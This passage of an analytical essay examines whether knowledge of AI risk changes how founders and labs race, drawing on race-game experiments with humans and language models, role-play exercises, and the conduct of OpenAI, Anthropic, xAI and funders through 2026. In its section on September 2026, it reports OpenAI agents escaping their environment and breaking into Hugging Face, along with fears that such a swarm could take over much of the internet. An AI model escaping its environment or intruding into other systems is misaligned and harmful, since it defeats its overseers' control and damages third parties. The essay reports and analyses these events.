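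Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race if it is certain its rival will race regardless. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because a country's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race, and they warn that belief in a race can be self-fulfilling. But Altman described roughly this case to Musk in May 2015. A founder who is sure that a rival will race gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, even in the assurance game. More evidence about the dangers of a race would not have changed that choice unless it also made holding back better than racing against a determined rival. Evidence that Google might slow down if nobody challenged it could have changed the choice, and Hoffman was arguing something close to that by 2017.

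## Experiments in which people race and know the risk

The competitors in those models calculate perfectly and care only about their payoffs. Real people do both less reliably, so experiments can help show how some of them race after being told the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran such a race with pairs of paid strangers recruited online.

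Two players each ran a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, they chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned a little more in each round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won £2, and tied players split it.

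Only a player who finished first or tied for first could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. Players read this rule, had to pass a test on the instructions, and saw their current risk in every round, so ignorance of the risk can't explain any choice of Unsafe.

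Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas give the average earnings of players who make the same choice every round. The last column shows what people did from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Always Unsafe, rival always Safe | Always Safe, rival always Unsafe | Both always Unsafe | Actual choices that were Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £1.18 | £2.19 | £0.11 | £1.22 | 64% |
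| 60% | £1.18 | £0.97 | £0.11 | £0.54 | 56% |
| 90% | £1.18 | £0.24 | £0.11 | £0.14 | 56% |

Suppose players can only always choose Safe or always choose Unsafe. At a 10% risk, Unsafe earns more whichever the rival chooses, and two players who choose Unsafe earn slightly more than two who choose Safe. At 60% and 90%, the players are in an assurance game. Safe earns more at 60% if the rival is more than 68% likely to choose it too, and at 90% a 3% likelihood is enough. Yet people in the 90% group chose Unsafe as often as people in the 60% group. A winner in the 90% group who chose Unsafe at the average rate had about a 51% chance of losing everything.

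### Two failed predictions

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that people would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%. They also expected people's attitudes to risk to predict their choices in the race. To measure those attitudes, they had everyone first pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 56p to a coin toss between 4p and £1.40. The people who picked riskier gambles did not choose Unsafe significantly more often. People may therefore choose Unsafe in a race even if they are not reckless by temperament, though picking a gamble for pennies could be a poor measure of temperament.

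The 8-point difference between the 10% group and the others is barely statistically significant. Fernández Domingos and Han collected most of the data for the 60% and 90% groups in 2024, then added the 10% group and finished it in July 2025. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. Nationality did not significantly predict choices, but the comparison is less reliable than it would be if they had randomly assigned people to all three groups.

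The difference between the groups gives some indication of the value of knowing the risk. Setbacks happened only at the end, so players could judge the risk only from the number in the instructions. Two players who believed that the maximum was 10% when it was 90% should therefore have behaved like the 10% group. Correcting them at the start would then have reduced their Unsafe choices from 64% to 56%. That is a small effect for such a large correction, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that founders would have held back if someone had told them how dangerous AI was.

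But money doesn't explain the 56% very well either. Fernández Domingos and Han modelled a population in which people copy the strategies that earn the most. At the model's main setting, people would choose Unsafe 99% of the time at a maximum of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%, according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that used language models as players. To fit the human data, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make the copying so weak that a person who saw another strategy earning £1 more would adopt it only 62% of the time.

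Some Unsafe moves made sense. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe move wins the race by half a step, and even at 90% it is worth nearly £2 on average, because the risk from one move in nine is only about 10%. That explains choosing Unsafe occasionally, but not most of the time. Some players may have enjoyed winning more than they valued the money, which would count as an incentive. Others may have understood every rule and still misjudged where their choices would lead, which would be a lack of strategic knowledge in a game that gave them all the facts. Fernández Domingos and Han asked everyone afterwards why they made their choices, but they don't analyse the answers in the paper.

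### Reacting to the rival

After both predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people. The clearest was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The odds were about 1.8 times as high in their fullest analysis and about 2.3 times as high in simpler ones. The 1.8 figure would raise a player's chance of choosing Unsafe from 50% to about 65%.

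Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a kind of analysis that allows some pairs to be more careless overall than others. It gives only about 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance. This analysis may be too strict, because the players were strangers, and two strangers who end up equally careless have probably influenced each other. They also warn that none of these figures isolates a causal effect, because each choice depends on the whole race so far.

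The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of switching to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant (p = 0.048). It was not significant when the analysis left out each player's first move (p = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. Winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers, but that is partly because choosing Unsafe is how a player gets ahead.

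Pham and colleagues grouped the human players by how they played. About half opened aggressively and then mostly copied their rival, and 39% started cautiously. These shares are rough because the groups overlap a good deal. But if half of all competitors open aggressively, a random pair has a 75% chance of including at least one who does, and a race among five has a 97% chance. Once an aggressive player has moved, the cautious ones have a reason to follow.

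People therefore seem to have responded more to their rival than to the stated risk. If founders are similar, a good account of what DeepMind was doing might have influenced OpenAI more than another estimate of the chance of extinction. The players also saw exactly what their rival had done once each round ended, whereas Musk was mostly guessing about Hassabis. But accurate information helps only if the rival is being careful, since players who saw an Unsafe move became more likely to race.

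### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues, who include Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same game in August 2026. Over the first five rounds, humans chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

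The models also differed in how they responded to the risk. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, as a player who had worked out the payoffs might. Gemini 3 Flash's rate of choosing Unsafe fell from 100% to 54%, while GPT-5-nano's stayed between 12% and 15%. All the models had the same rules and prize, so neither knowledge nor incentives in the ordinary sense can explain the differences.

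The instructions mattered far more. When Pham and colleagues added a description of the company's executive, changing the executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In humans, measured risk attitude was almost uncorrelated with play (−0.015).

They also ran races with three, four and five companies, using the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Many formal models predict that extra competitors make a race more dangerous, but neither rate rose steadily as companies were added. This is poor evidence against the prediction, because adding a company also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompt.

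Pham and colleagues doubted that returning a valid move shows that a model understands the game, so they tested the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Some of the humans may also have known the rules but had trouble calculating payoffs, since people can pass a test on the instructions without working out a strategy.

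They then gave that model more knowledge. In 30 races it received a card with the correct payoff, progress and risk for each pair of moves in the current round, and in 30 others it did not. It chose Unsafe 61% of the time with the card and 52% without. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, so the rise could be due to chance. The card also described only the current round, in which Unsafe looks attractive, so the result is at most a small example of how correct but short-sighted analysis might encourage racing. The model's choices also changed when Pham and colleagues told the same game as a different story, so its results are weak evidence.

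### Role-played races

Other researchers have put people in much more realistic races, but with less experimental control. In Intelligence Rising, players act as government leaders and technology executives and use cards and dice to develop AI over four or five hours. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 of these games over four years.

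Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that a race usually develops between the companies, which stress safety to governments but often give it low priority internally. Governments that think they are losing sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI. The companies' behaviour resembles the incentives explanation's prediction that founders will agree in words without changing what they do.

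However, a player who acts as a technology executive is partly showing how they think executives behave. If most players have read that AI companies race, they will probably race. The rules can also encourage racing. In one game, everyone loses if somebody develops a transformative technology without enough safety, but a player can win by becoming much more powerful than everyone else. A facilitator decides much of what happens next, and there is no comparison group that plays without knowing the danger.

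The think tank RAND has run a larger series of exercises about a crisis after AGI appears. Rich Girven counts 52 two-hour sessions, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time, or about 13 players a session. The players included policymakers and industry leaders, who are closer than online volunteers to the people whose decisions matter. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found in *Infinite Potential* that, in one group of these exercises, participants who thought the first country to get AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if the US government had to bypass its normal procedures.

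That somewhat supports the knowledge explanation, since people in the same role made different recommendations because their beliefs about AGI differed. But nobody assigned those beliefs at random, and people who already favour aggressive policies may be quicker to believe in a first-mover advantage.

Who knows the risk may matter as much as whether anyone does. One player described two tabletop games in which only one government was competent and very worried about AI. In one game it was the American government, which led an international pause, and humanity won easily. In the other it was the Chinese government, which had much less leverage, and the AIs won easily. Two games are weak evidence, but a well-informed founder with a small lab would have been in a position more like China's.

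Gruetzemacher told Axios that he wanted members of the Trump administration to play Intelligence Rising so that they would see the need for some coordination. He evidently thinks that learning about a race can change how people act in one, but nobody seems to have checked whether his players behave differently after the game.

### An experiment that would vary what people know

None of these studies can settle the question about founders. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's race could win at most a few pounds, and the race was over in minutes. A careless winner also ruined only themselves, while the loser was safe. In the 90% group, a player facing a rival who always chose Unsafe could earn 33p on average by falling half a step behind and then copying the rival, compared with 14p for matching the rival from the start. A real AI catastrophe would harm the loser too, and it is unclear how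 that shared danger would change the results.

Unlike DeepMind's and OpenAI's founders, the players also had no choice about whether to enter the race. Every group knew the risk, so there was no direct comparison between informed and uninformed people.

*People escalate against a competitor labelled human* (2026) reports an auction experiment with 1,395 people that varied what bidders believed about their opponent. They bid more aggressively when the opponent was labelled human than when it was labelled an optimising machine. This is a partial precedent for varying what people know, and the same approach could work for entry into an AI race.

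Two players would already be racing, and a third would choose whether to join them or take a fixed payment and stay out. A disaster would cost all three their earnings and cancel a donation to charity, so that outsiders would lose too. The researchers would toss a coin to decide whether the third player first saw accurate results from earlier games, showing how much a newcomer had raised the chance of disaster. They would toss it again to decide whether joining brought a large private bonus or a small one. They would ask everyone to estimate the danger before choosing, so that they could tell whether people who ignored the warning had believed it.

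If ignorance is the main problem, the warning should keep people out whether the bonus is large or small. If incentives are the main problem, people offered the large bonus should join about as often with the warning as without it. A value-of-information calculation suggests a result between these two, with the warning working only when the bonus is below a certain size. Some players could also be allowed to buy the results instead of receiving them free. This would show whether the people with the most to gain from joining are the least willing to learn the results.

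Such an experiment would be cheap. Detecting a fall from 64% to 56% in the share of people who join takes nearly 600 decisions in each group compared. With four groups, and two existing competitors for every newcomer, the experiment would need about 7,000 people, costing about £28,000 at £4 each. Testing whether an effect of that size disappears when the bonus is large would take about twice as many people. Finding suitable subjects would be harder, because people playing for a few pounds are not much like Musk or Altman. People about to start or fund an AI company would be better subjects, but there are few of them, and they would probably guess what the experiment was for.

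## What people did once the warnings were widely known, 2017 to 2026

Nobody has run that experiment on real founders. A rough substitute is the conduct of the many people who funded, started or ran AI companies after 2017, knowing most of what the early founders may have lacked. This sample is skewed, because people who found the case against joining the race convincing would usually have stayed out. It can therefore show how knowledge affects those who take part anyway, but not how often it deters a founder.

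### Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board

A donor with little to gain ought to be the easiest to warn. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017), a foundation that had made AI risk one of its priorities, published its reasons for recommending $30 million to OpenAI over three years. It listed Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* among its sources. The foundation had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly, but OpenAI's statements had changed and the foundation no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

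The foundation expected to do the most good through its influence on OpenAI. Its director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board, visit about once a week, and oversee safety and governance with one other board member. The foundation thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk.

In the founder's sum, Karnofsky was trying to lower S, the risk of catastrophe if OpenAI got to AGI first. Since OpenAI already existed, the downside to weigh against this was any extra hurry the money would cause. The published reasoning doesn't mention that downside. One question the foundation planned to ask later was whether OpenAI still seemed to be one of the few leading research groups. A lab that had slowed down for safety would have done badly on that question.

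The extra hurry may not have been trivial. The foundation was giving OpenAI $10 million a year to spend as it liked, enough to buy most of the 5,000 GPUs Sutskever asked for four months later. But OpenAI had other donors and might have bought the chips without the foundation's money.

Hoffman made the objection at the time, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. He wrote that the foundation had made its largest grant ever in order to buy a board seat, and he suspected that OpenAI's existence would make it harder for organisations working on the long-term problem to raise money.

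The foundation's staff had no shares in OpenAI, but they did have personal ties to it. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Some of the people best placed to explain why OpenAI mattered therefore worked there, though this doesn't show that the judgement was insincere.

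The board seat gave the foundation less influence than it had hoped. OpenAI took on investors in 2019, and Karnofsky left the board in 2021. In November 2023 four directors, including Helen Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff, many of whom were about to sell shares at a high price, threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The dispute wasn't clearly about safety, but it showed that a board has little power when the staff can leave and take the company's value with them.

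### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, two months after Musk left. In it, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger, according to the charter, would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

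OpenAI evidently understood the problem when it wrote its charter. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can take every precaution if the follower doesn't mind losing to it. With the charter's promise, OpenAI in effect announced in advance that it would be such a follower, at least towards rivals it approved of.

But OpenAI kept the right to decide which rivals qualified, and the clause applied only if one of them got close first. It didn't cover two labs getting close at the same time, when the model predicts the least safety.

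The situation that OpenAI's 2018 charter anticipated seems to have roughly come about in 2026. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI's leaders were invoking the arrival of AGI when they released GPT-6 Astra that September. Later that month, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as winning the race. There is no public sign that OpenAI considered assisting Anthropic. OpenAI could answer that it had reached the threshold just as soon, or that Anthropic didn't share its values, and nobody outside OpenAI had the standing to dispute either answer. A promise is easy to make when the promiser can interpret it away, so the charter is good evidence of what OpenAI's leaders knew in 2018 but only weak evidence that they were prepared to give anything up.

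### Why Anthropic's founders started another lab

Anthropic's founders knew more about AI races than anyone who had founded an AI company before them, because they had taken part in one at OpenAI. The journalist Karen Hao reports that Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale up language models as fast as possible but delay their release to gain lead time. His team built GPT-3 and published the results in 2020, which encouraged researchers at Google, DeepMind and Facebook to ask for the resources to build similar models. Executives at Google and Facebook mostly refused until ChatGPT appeared.

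In his November 2026 essay, Amodei explains why he thought another lab would help. Anthropic would publish safety techniques that others could adopt, and its practices would attract researchers whom competitors also wanted. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few such messages, according to him, those companies become much more interested in that practice. He calls this a "race to the top". He says the aim was to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without Anthropic.

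That is the right test, and it adds a benefit that the founder's sum left out. Let h be the amount by which the new lab's example lowers the risk from its rivals. Founding the lab then reduces the total risk if

q(R − S) + (1 − q)h > d.

With the invented numbers used earlier (R = 80%, S = 40%, q = 25% and d = 12 points), the lab backfires by 2 points when h is 0 and breaks even when h is about 2.7 points. So a founder who thinks a good example would lower rivals' risk from 80% to 77% can know every argument against a new lab and still sincerely conclude that it should exist.

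Some evidence suggests that h is above 0. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy of not training models too capable for its safeguards. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind did in May 2024. It is harder to tell whether the two companies also copied Anthropic's caution. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally, arguing that stopping made little sense while competitors carried on.

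Amodei also writes that the race to the top works better if Anthropic is the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". No earlier founder seems to have stated this downside so plainly in public. But Amodei was writing five years after the founding, as the head of a company that had just sold shares to the public, so the essay can't prove that he weighed the downside the same way in 2021. Anthropic's handling of its first model is better evidence.

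### Holding back Claude, 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude, its chatbot, in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research and chose not to release it. The company said the following year that it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and Amodei has since said that he feared setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, saying that the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

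Anthropic's Dario Amodei had a product ready, knew that releasing it would make rivals hurry, and held it back for months. This is the closest thing to a test of what a well-informed founder would do. OpenAI then became the company people associated with AI, and Anthropic spent years catching up. The delay is evidence against the view that incentives always override knowledge.

Amodei may have waited because he thought Anthropic had little to lose. OpenAI's own staff didn't expect ChatGPT to be a sensation, so he probably didn't know how much he was giving up. Anthropic also had few people to sell or support a product. The delay shows that he was willing to forgo an uncertain gain, but not that he would have forgone the success ChatGPT actually had.

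Holding Claude back didn't achieve much either. If releasing it in August would have set off the same frenzy, waiting postponed the frenzy by about four months. If each year of preparation cuts risk by 2 percentage points, which is an invented rate, that delay reduced risk by less than 1 point. Amodei has said he suspects the decision was right but that it isn't clear-cut.

Much of the problem was that nobody outside Anthropic could see its restraint. If Mallaby is right that a false rumour hurried ChatGPT out, OpenAI was racing against a launch that Anthropic had decided not to make. Anthropic gave up its own launch and gained nothing in return, much as in the models where a firm learns too late that its rival has stopped. It could have announced the decision, but that would have revealed that it had a chatbot worth holding back, which might have alarmed OpenAI just as much. A private agreement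 between the two companies would have avoided this, but Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI less than two years earlier and relations were poor.

So knowledge did change what one founder did, but OpenAI undid most of the effect by releasing ChatGPT. Whether Anthropic should then have kept holding back its own product is a separate question. Once ChatGPT was out, releasing a similar product added much less pressure to hurry than it would have in August, and a founder who cared only about what was good for the world might well have released it.

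Anthropic's later conduct is harder to defend on those grounds. In the spring of 2023 it was telling investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. In March 2024 it released a model that beat OpenAI's best on many tests. By August 2026, Karpf notes, it was boasting of a $30 trillion market. Anthropic had first said it didn't want to push the field forward, but by then it was saying it needed to lead the field in order to influence it. Amodei maintains that his theory of change is the same, and says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Both claims could be true, but the new argument, unlike the old one, supports doing whatever makes the company most successful.

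### Musk's second lab

Musk had been told more often than almost anyone that starting a lab could backfire. He had received Hassabis's warning in 2016 and Karpathy's in 2018, and had spent years complaining about what OpenAI became. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He incorporated xAI that same month and announced it in July, and the company released a chatbot, Grok, in November.

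Elon Musk said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but a pause wasn't realistic, so he would try to build it in a good way. He wanted xAI's machine to be as curious as possible about the universe, and he thought such a machine would want to keep humanity around because people are interesting.

Musk didn't technically break the terms of the letter, because the first Grok was weaker than GPT-4. But a pause on everything above GPT-4 would have been very convenient for a newcomer who hadn't yet matched it. His stated reason also didn't require years of thought about AI risk, since curious scientists often interfere with the things that interest them. The best defence of his decision is that one more lab probably sped up the race less in 2023 than it would have in 2015, but Musk doesn't seem to have used it.

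xAI is the hardest case for the view that the early founders only lacked information. The same person made much the same choice twice, and the second time he had seen how the first turned out.

### Preferring a pause, January to September 2026

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, somebody asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh quote his answer, "I think so", and Amodei's, "I would prefer that." Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. If both men meant what they said, they were in an assurance game and knew it. But the question was hypothetical, and they gave up nothing by saying yes.

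By September, company leaders were saying much more alarming things. In August, a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped their intended environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Curi and colleagues report that OpenAI paused some frontier development as a result. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

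In an essay on 12 September, Amodei called for pacing and gave two reasons for having changed his mind. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable and no better aligned, could take over much of the internet.

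He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. The other two needed cooperation, and he pointed out that some kinds of agreement between competitors are legally difficult without government help.

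He also said he had thought the 2023 pause letter made little sense because it wasn't clear what anyone would do with the extra time. Models in 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so he thought studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. If he is right, a strategist before 2015 who persuaded everyone to wait would have gained years that were of little use to safety researchers.

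That seems too strong. A pause also gives governments time to prepare, and far less money was at stake in 2023. The argument also implies, worryingly, that the right time to slow down is always after the models have become dangerous enough to be worth studying, when each company has more to lose by stopping. Still, it is a real argument about the value of delay, and Amodei could have believed it even if he had no financial stake.

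Karpf offers a commercial explanation instead. He agrees that a race to the bottom is dangerous and is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, but he points out that Anthropic was ahead and about to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has something to gain when everyone slows down. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would provide time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

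This explains Amodei's enthusiasm better than Altman's or Musk's, since those two endorsed the proposal even though they were behind. But an endorsement requires little sacrifice. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that OpenAI would delay its own sale of shares, which does look like a sacrifice, though the delay may have had other causes. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

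The US government wasn't persuaded. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said that week, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Like Altman writing about Google in 2015, he assumed that a rival would race regardless, so only evidence about how China would respond to a pause could rebut his argument.

### Limits, delays and who can reverse them

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had decided to put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the explanation that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first. Amodei called six weeks very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few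 months" means three, Anthropic was giving up nearly half of a typical lead.

As far as the record shows, that is more than the early founders ever gave up for safety. But Anthropic was financially comfortable at the time, having raised $81 billion eleven days earlier in the largest public offering on record, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. It had also continued to make progress. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes charts with three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November. The November model was a marked improvement on the best one on sale. This is consistent with Amodei's statement in September that pacing didn't mean halting training, but it shows how far a company can advance while it paces.

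Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, notes that Amodei had previously called for 60. Perhaps 14 days was the longest wait one company could manage alone, and 60 is what he would accept if everyone had to wait. If so, the 46-day difference roughly measures how much the lack of coordination shortened the wait. Anthropic might equally have compromised on a principle to keep to its production schedule.

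Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's proposal for limits, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's essay. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there were no limits. That is a little unfair, since a limit that rises only when safeguards improve could still slow a company down a great deal. The effect depends on who decides that the safeguards are sufficient, and Altman and Brockman also wrote that it is imperative to continue building smarter AI.

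Pachocki had already suggested perplexity as a yardstick, as Stanciuc (2026) described in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If p is the probability the model gave to each word or part of a word that came next, the loss is the average of −ln p, and the perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2 means a perplexity of about 7.4, so the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between seven or eight equally likely options. Each lab could promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

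Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he thought loss was a poor basis for a limit. It ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well, and much of a model's ability now comes from that stage. He also thought the limit would be easy to game, because a company that had reached it could do more reinforcement learning, and the limit would give it a reason to.

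The technical objections look sound, but a company that wanted to appear willing without being bound would have raised the same ones, and at this stage nobody could tell the difference. The exchange did get two rivals to show each other data that AI companies had long treated as among their most sensitive secrets, and Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests that this kind of visibility makes pacing easier to sustain. OpenAI may also have concluded from the exchange that it needed to hurry, given what the November model looked like.

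Outside evaluators face a similar problem. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. That is a respectable reason for a company worried about a race, but the removal means rivals have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing that evidence.

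None of this had produced a binding limit on the pace of AI development by 5 December 2026.

| Step in 2026 | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some frontier development after the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI |
| Anthropic admits embedded evaluators | Anthropic |
| Six AI companies sign a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight | Each company |
| Anthropic delays pretraining by at least six weeks and adopts a 14-day wait | Anthropic |
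| Altman and Brockman propose limits on superintelligence | Nobody has adopted any yet |

The accord came closest to a collective agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, says it creates no legally binding rules. It dealt with oversight and didn't ask anyone to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

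Amodei's November essay goes further and outlines a law that would require testing, put evaluators inside companies, limit how fast AI could improve itself, and block the training or deployment of models above certain thresholds unless safety had kept up. Hard lobbying by Anthropic for such a law would be better evidence of sincerity than any essay. But a company that is ahead can comply more easily than its rivals, and Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who fear that intervention would mainly protect the leading firms.

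### Three readings of the record

One view is that incentives overrode knowledge. Everyone in these cases could describe the race, and nearly everyone found a reason to treat their own part in it as an exception. Open Philanthropy wanted influence, Anthropic wanted to set an example, and Musk wanted a more curious machine, but they all acted in much the same way. Restraint appeared when it required little sacrifice, as with Claude in 2022, or when the company had just raised $81 billion. In its September post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic said it would expect its figures to shift if there were coordination on pacing, which is roughly what this view predicts of a firm that won't slow much by itself.

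The incentive explanation can be made to fit almost anything. If a six-week delay shows only that a delay of that length was compatible with the incentives, it is hard to imagine a delay that would count as evidence of anything else. The explanation also fits Open Philanthropy poorly, unless wanting to matter counts as an incentive. Perhaps it should, but then most charitable work is open to the same suspicion.

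The alternative explanation is that informed people judged in good faith that taking part was safer than abstaining. The case for taking part was much stronger after 2017 than in 2010, because the labs already existed, one more participant changed the speed of AI development less, and a conscientious person who declined a job or a board seat left it to somebody else. The calculation with h shows how small a benefit would be enough to justify taking part.

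An exchange between two Anthropic employees makes this reading easier to believe. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of what Coxon said. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but he stayed because he believed Anthropic was trying its best. The two had access to much the same information and presumably had similar financial reasons to stay, so ignorance and money explain their different choices less well than a disagreement about whether it helps to work inside the company.

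People who join a lab to make it safer can act in good faith and still be wrong, though. They rarely find out what would have happened if they hadn't joined, and everyone around them has made the same choice. If their judgement is slightly too favourable to taking part, nothing in their daily work will correct it. Their salaries add an incentive to the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for an action to be taken by the people who judge it most favourably.

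A third view is that knowledge does change behavior, but slowly and only when rivals can move together. The Claude episode fits this view best. One founder held back because of what he knew, but his rival couldn't see that he had, and the effect was gone in a few months. In 2026 several companies began to hold back a little at about the same time. They did so in public, outsiders were starting to check, and the companies were asking for rules that would bind all of them. People who had been writing about races since 2008 had supplied much of the vocabulary. The early research therefore had some effect, though it took 18 years and nobody has yet signed anything enforceable.

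This reading is the most hopeful and probably the closest to what happened in 2026, but it is less reassuring about the period before 2015. Amodei had known the arguments for more than a decade, but by his account a sudden acceleration and an attack by a swarm of agents changed his mind. In 2010, a strategist could have given DeepMind's founders the arguments but could not have shown them an incident like that. The later record suggests that arguments alone would have made some of them more careful about how they built AI but would not have stopped many of them from building it.

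## Earlier technologies: whether new information stopped the work

Physicists built the atomic bomb because they feared a German one, and in the late 1950s Americans hurried to build missiles because they feared a Soviet lead. Both groups learned during the work that their rival was far behind. Molecular biologists in the 1970s came to suspect that their own experiments were dangerous, and they paused them. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI never got such clear news, but these cases offer some guide to how they might have responded to it.

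### What the Allies learned in 1944

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. In August 1939, after German scientists had split the uranium atom, he and Einstein urged President Roosevelt to start an atomic programme. Roosevelt approved one in October 1941. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year.

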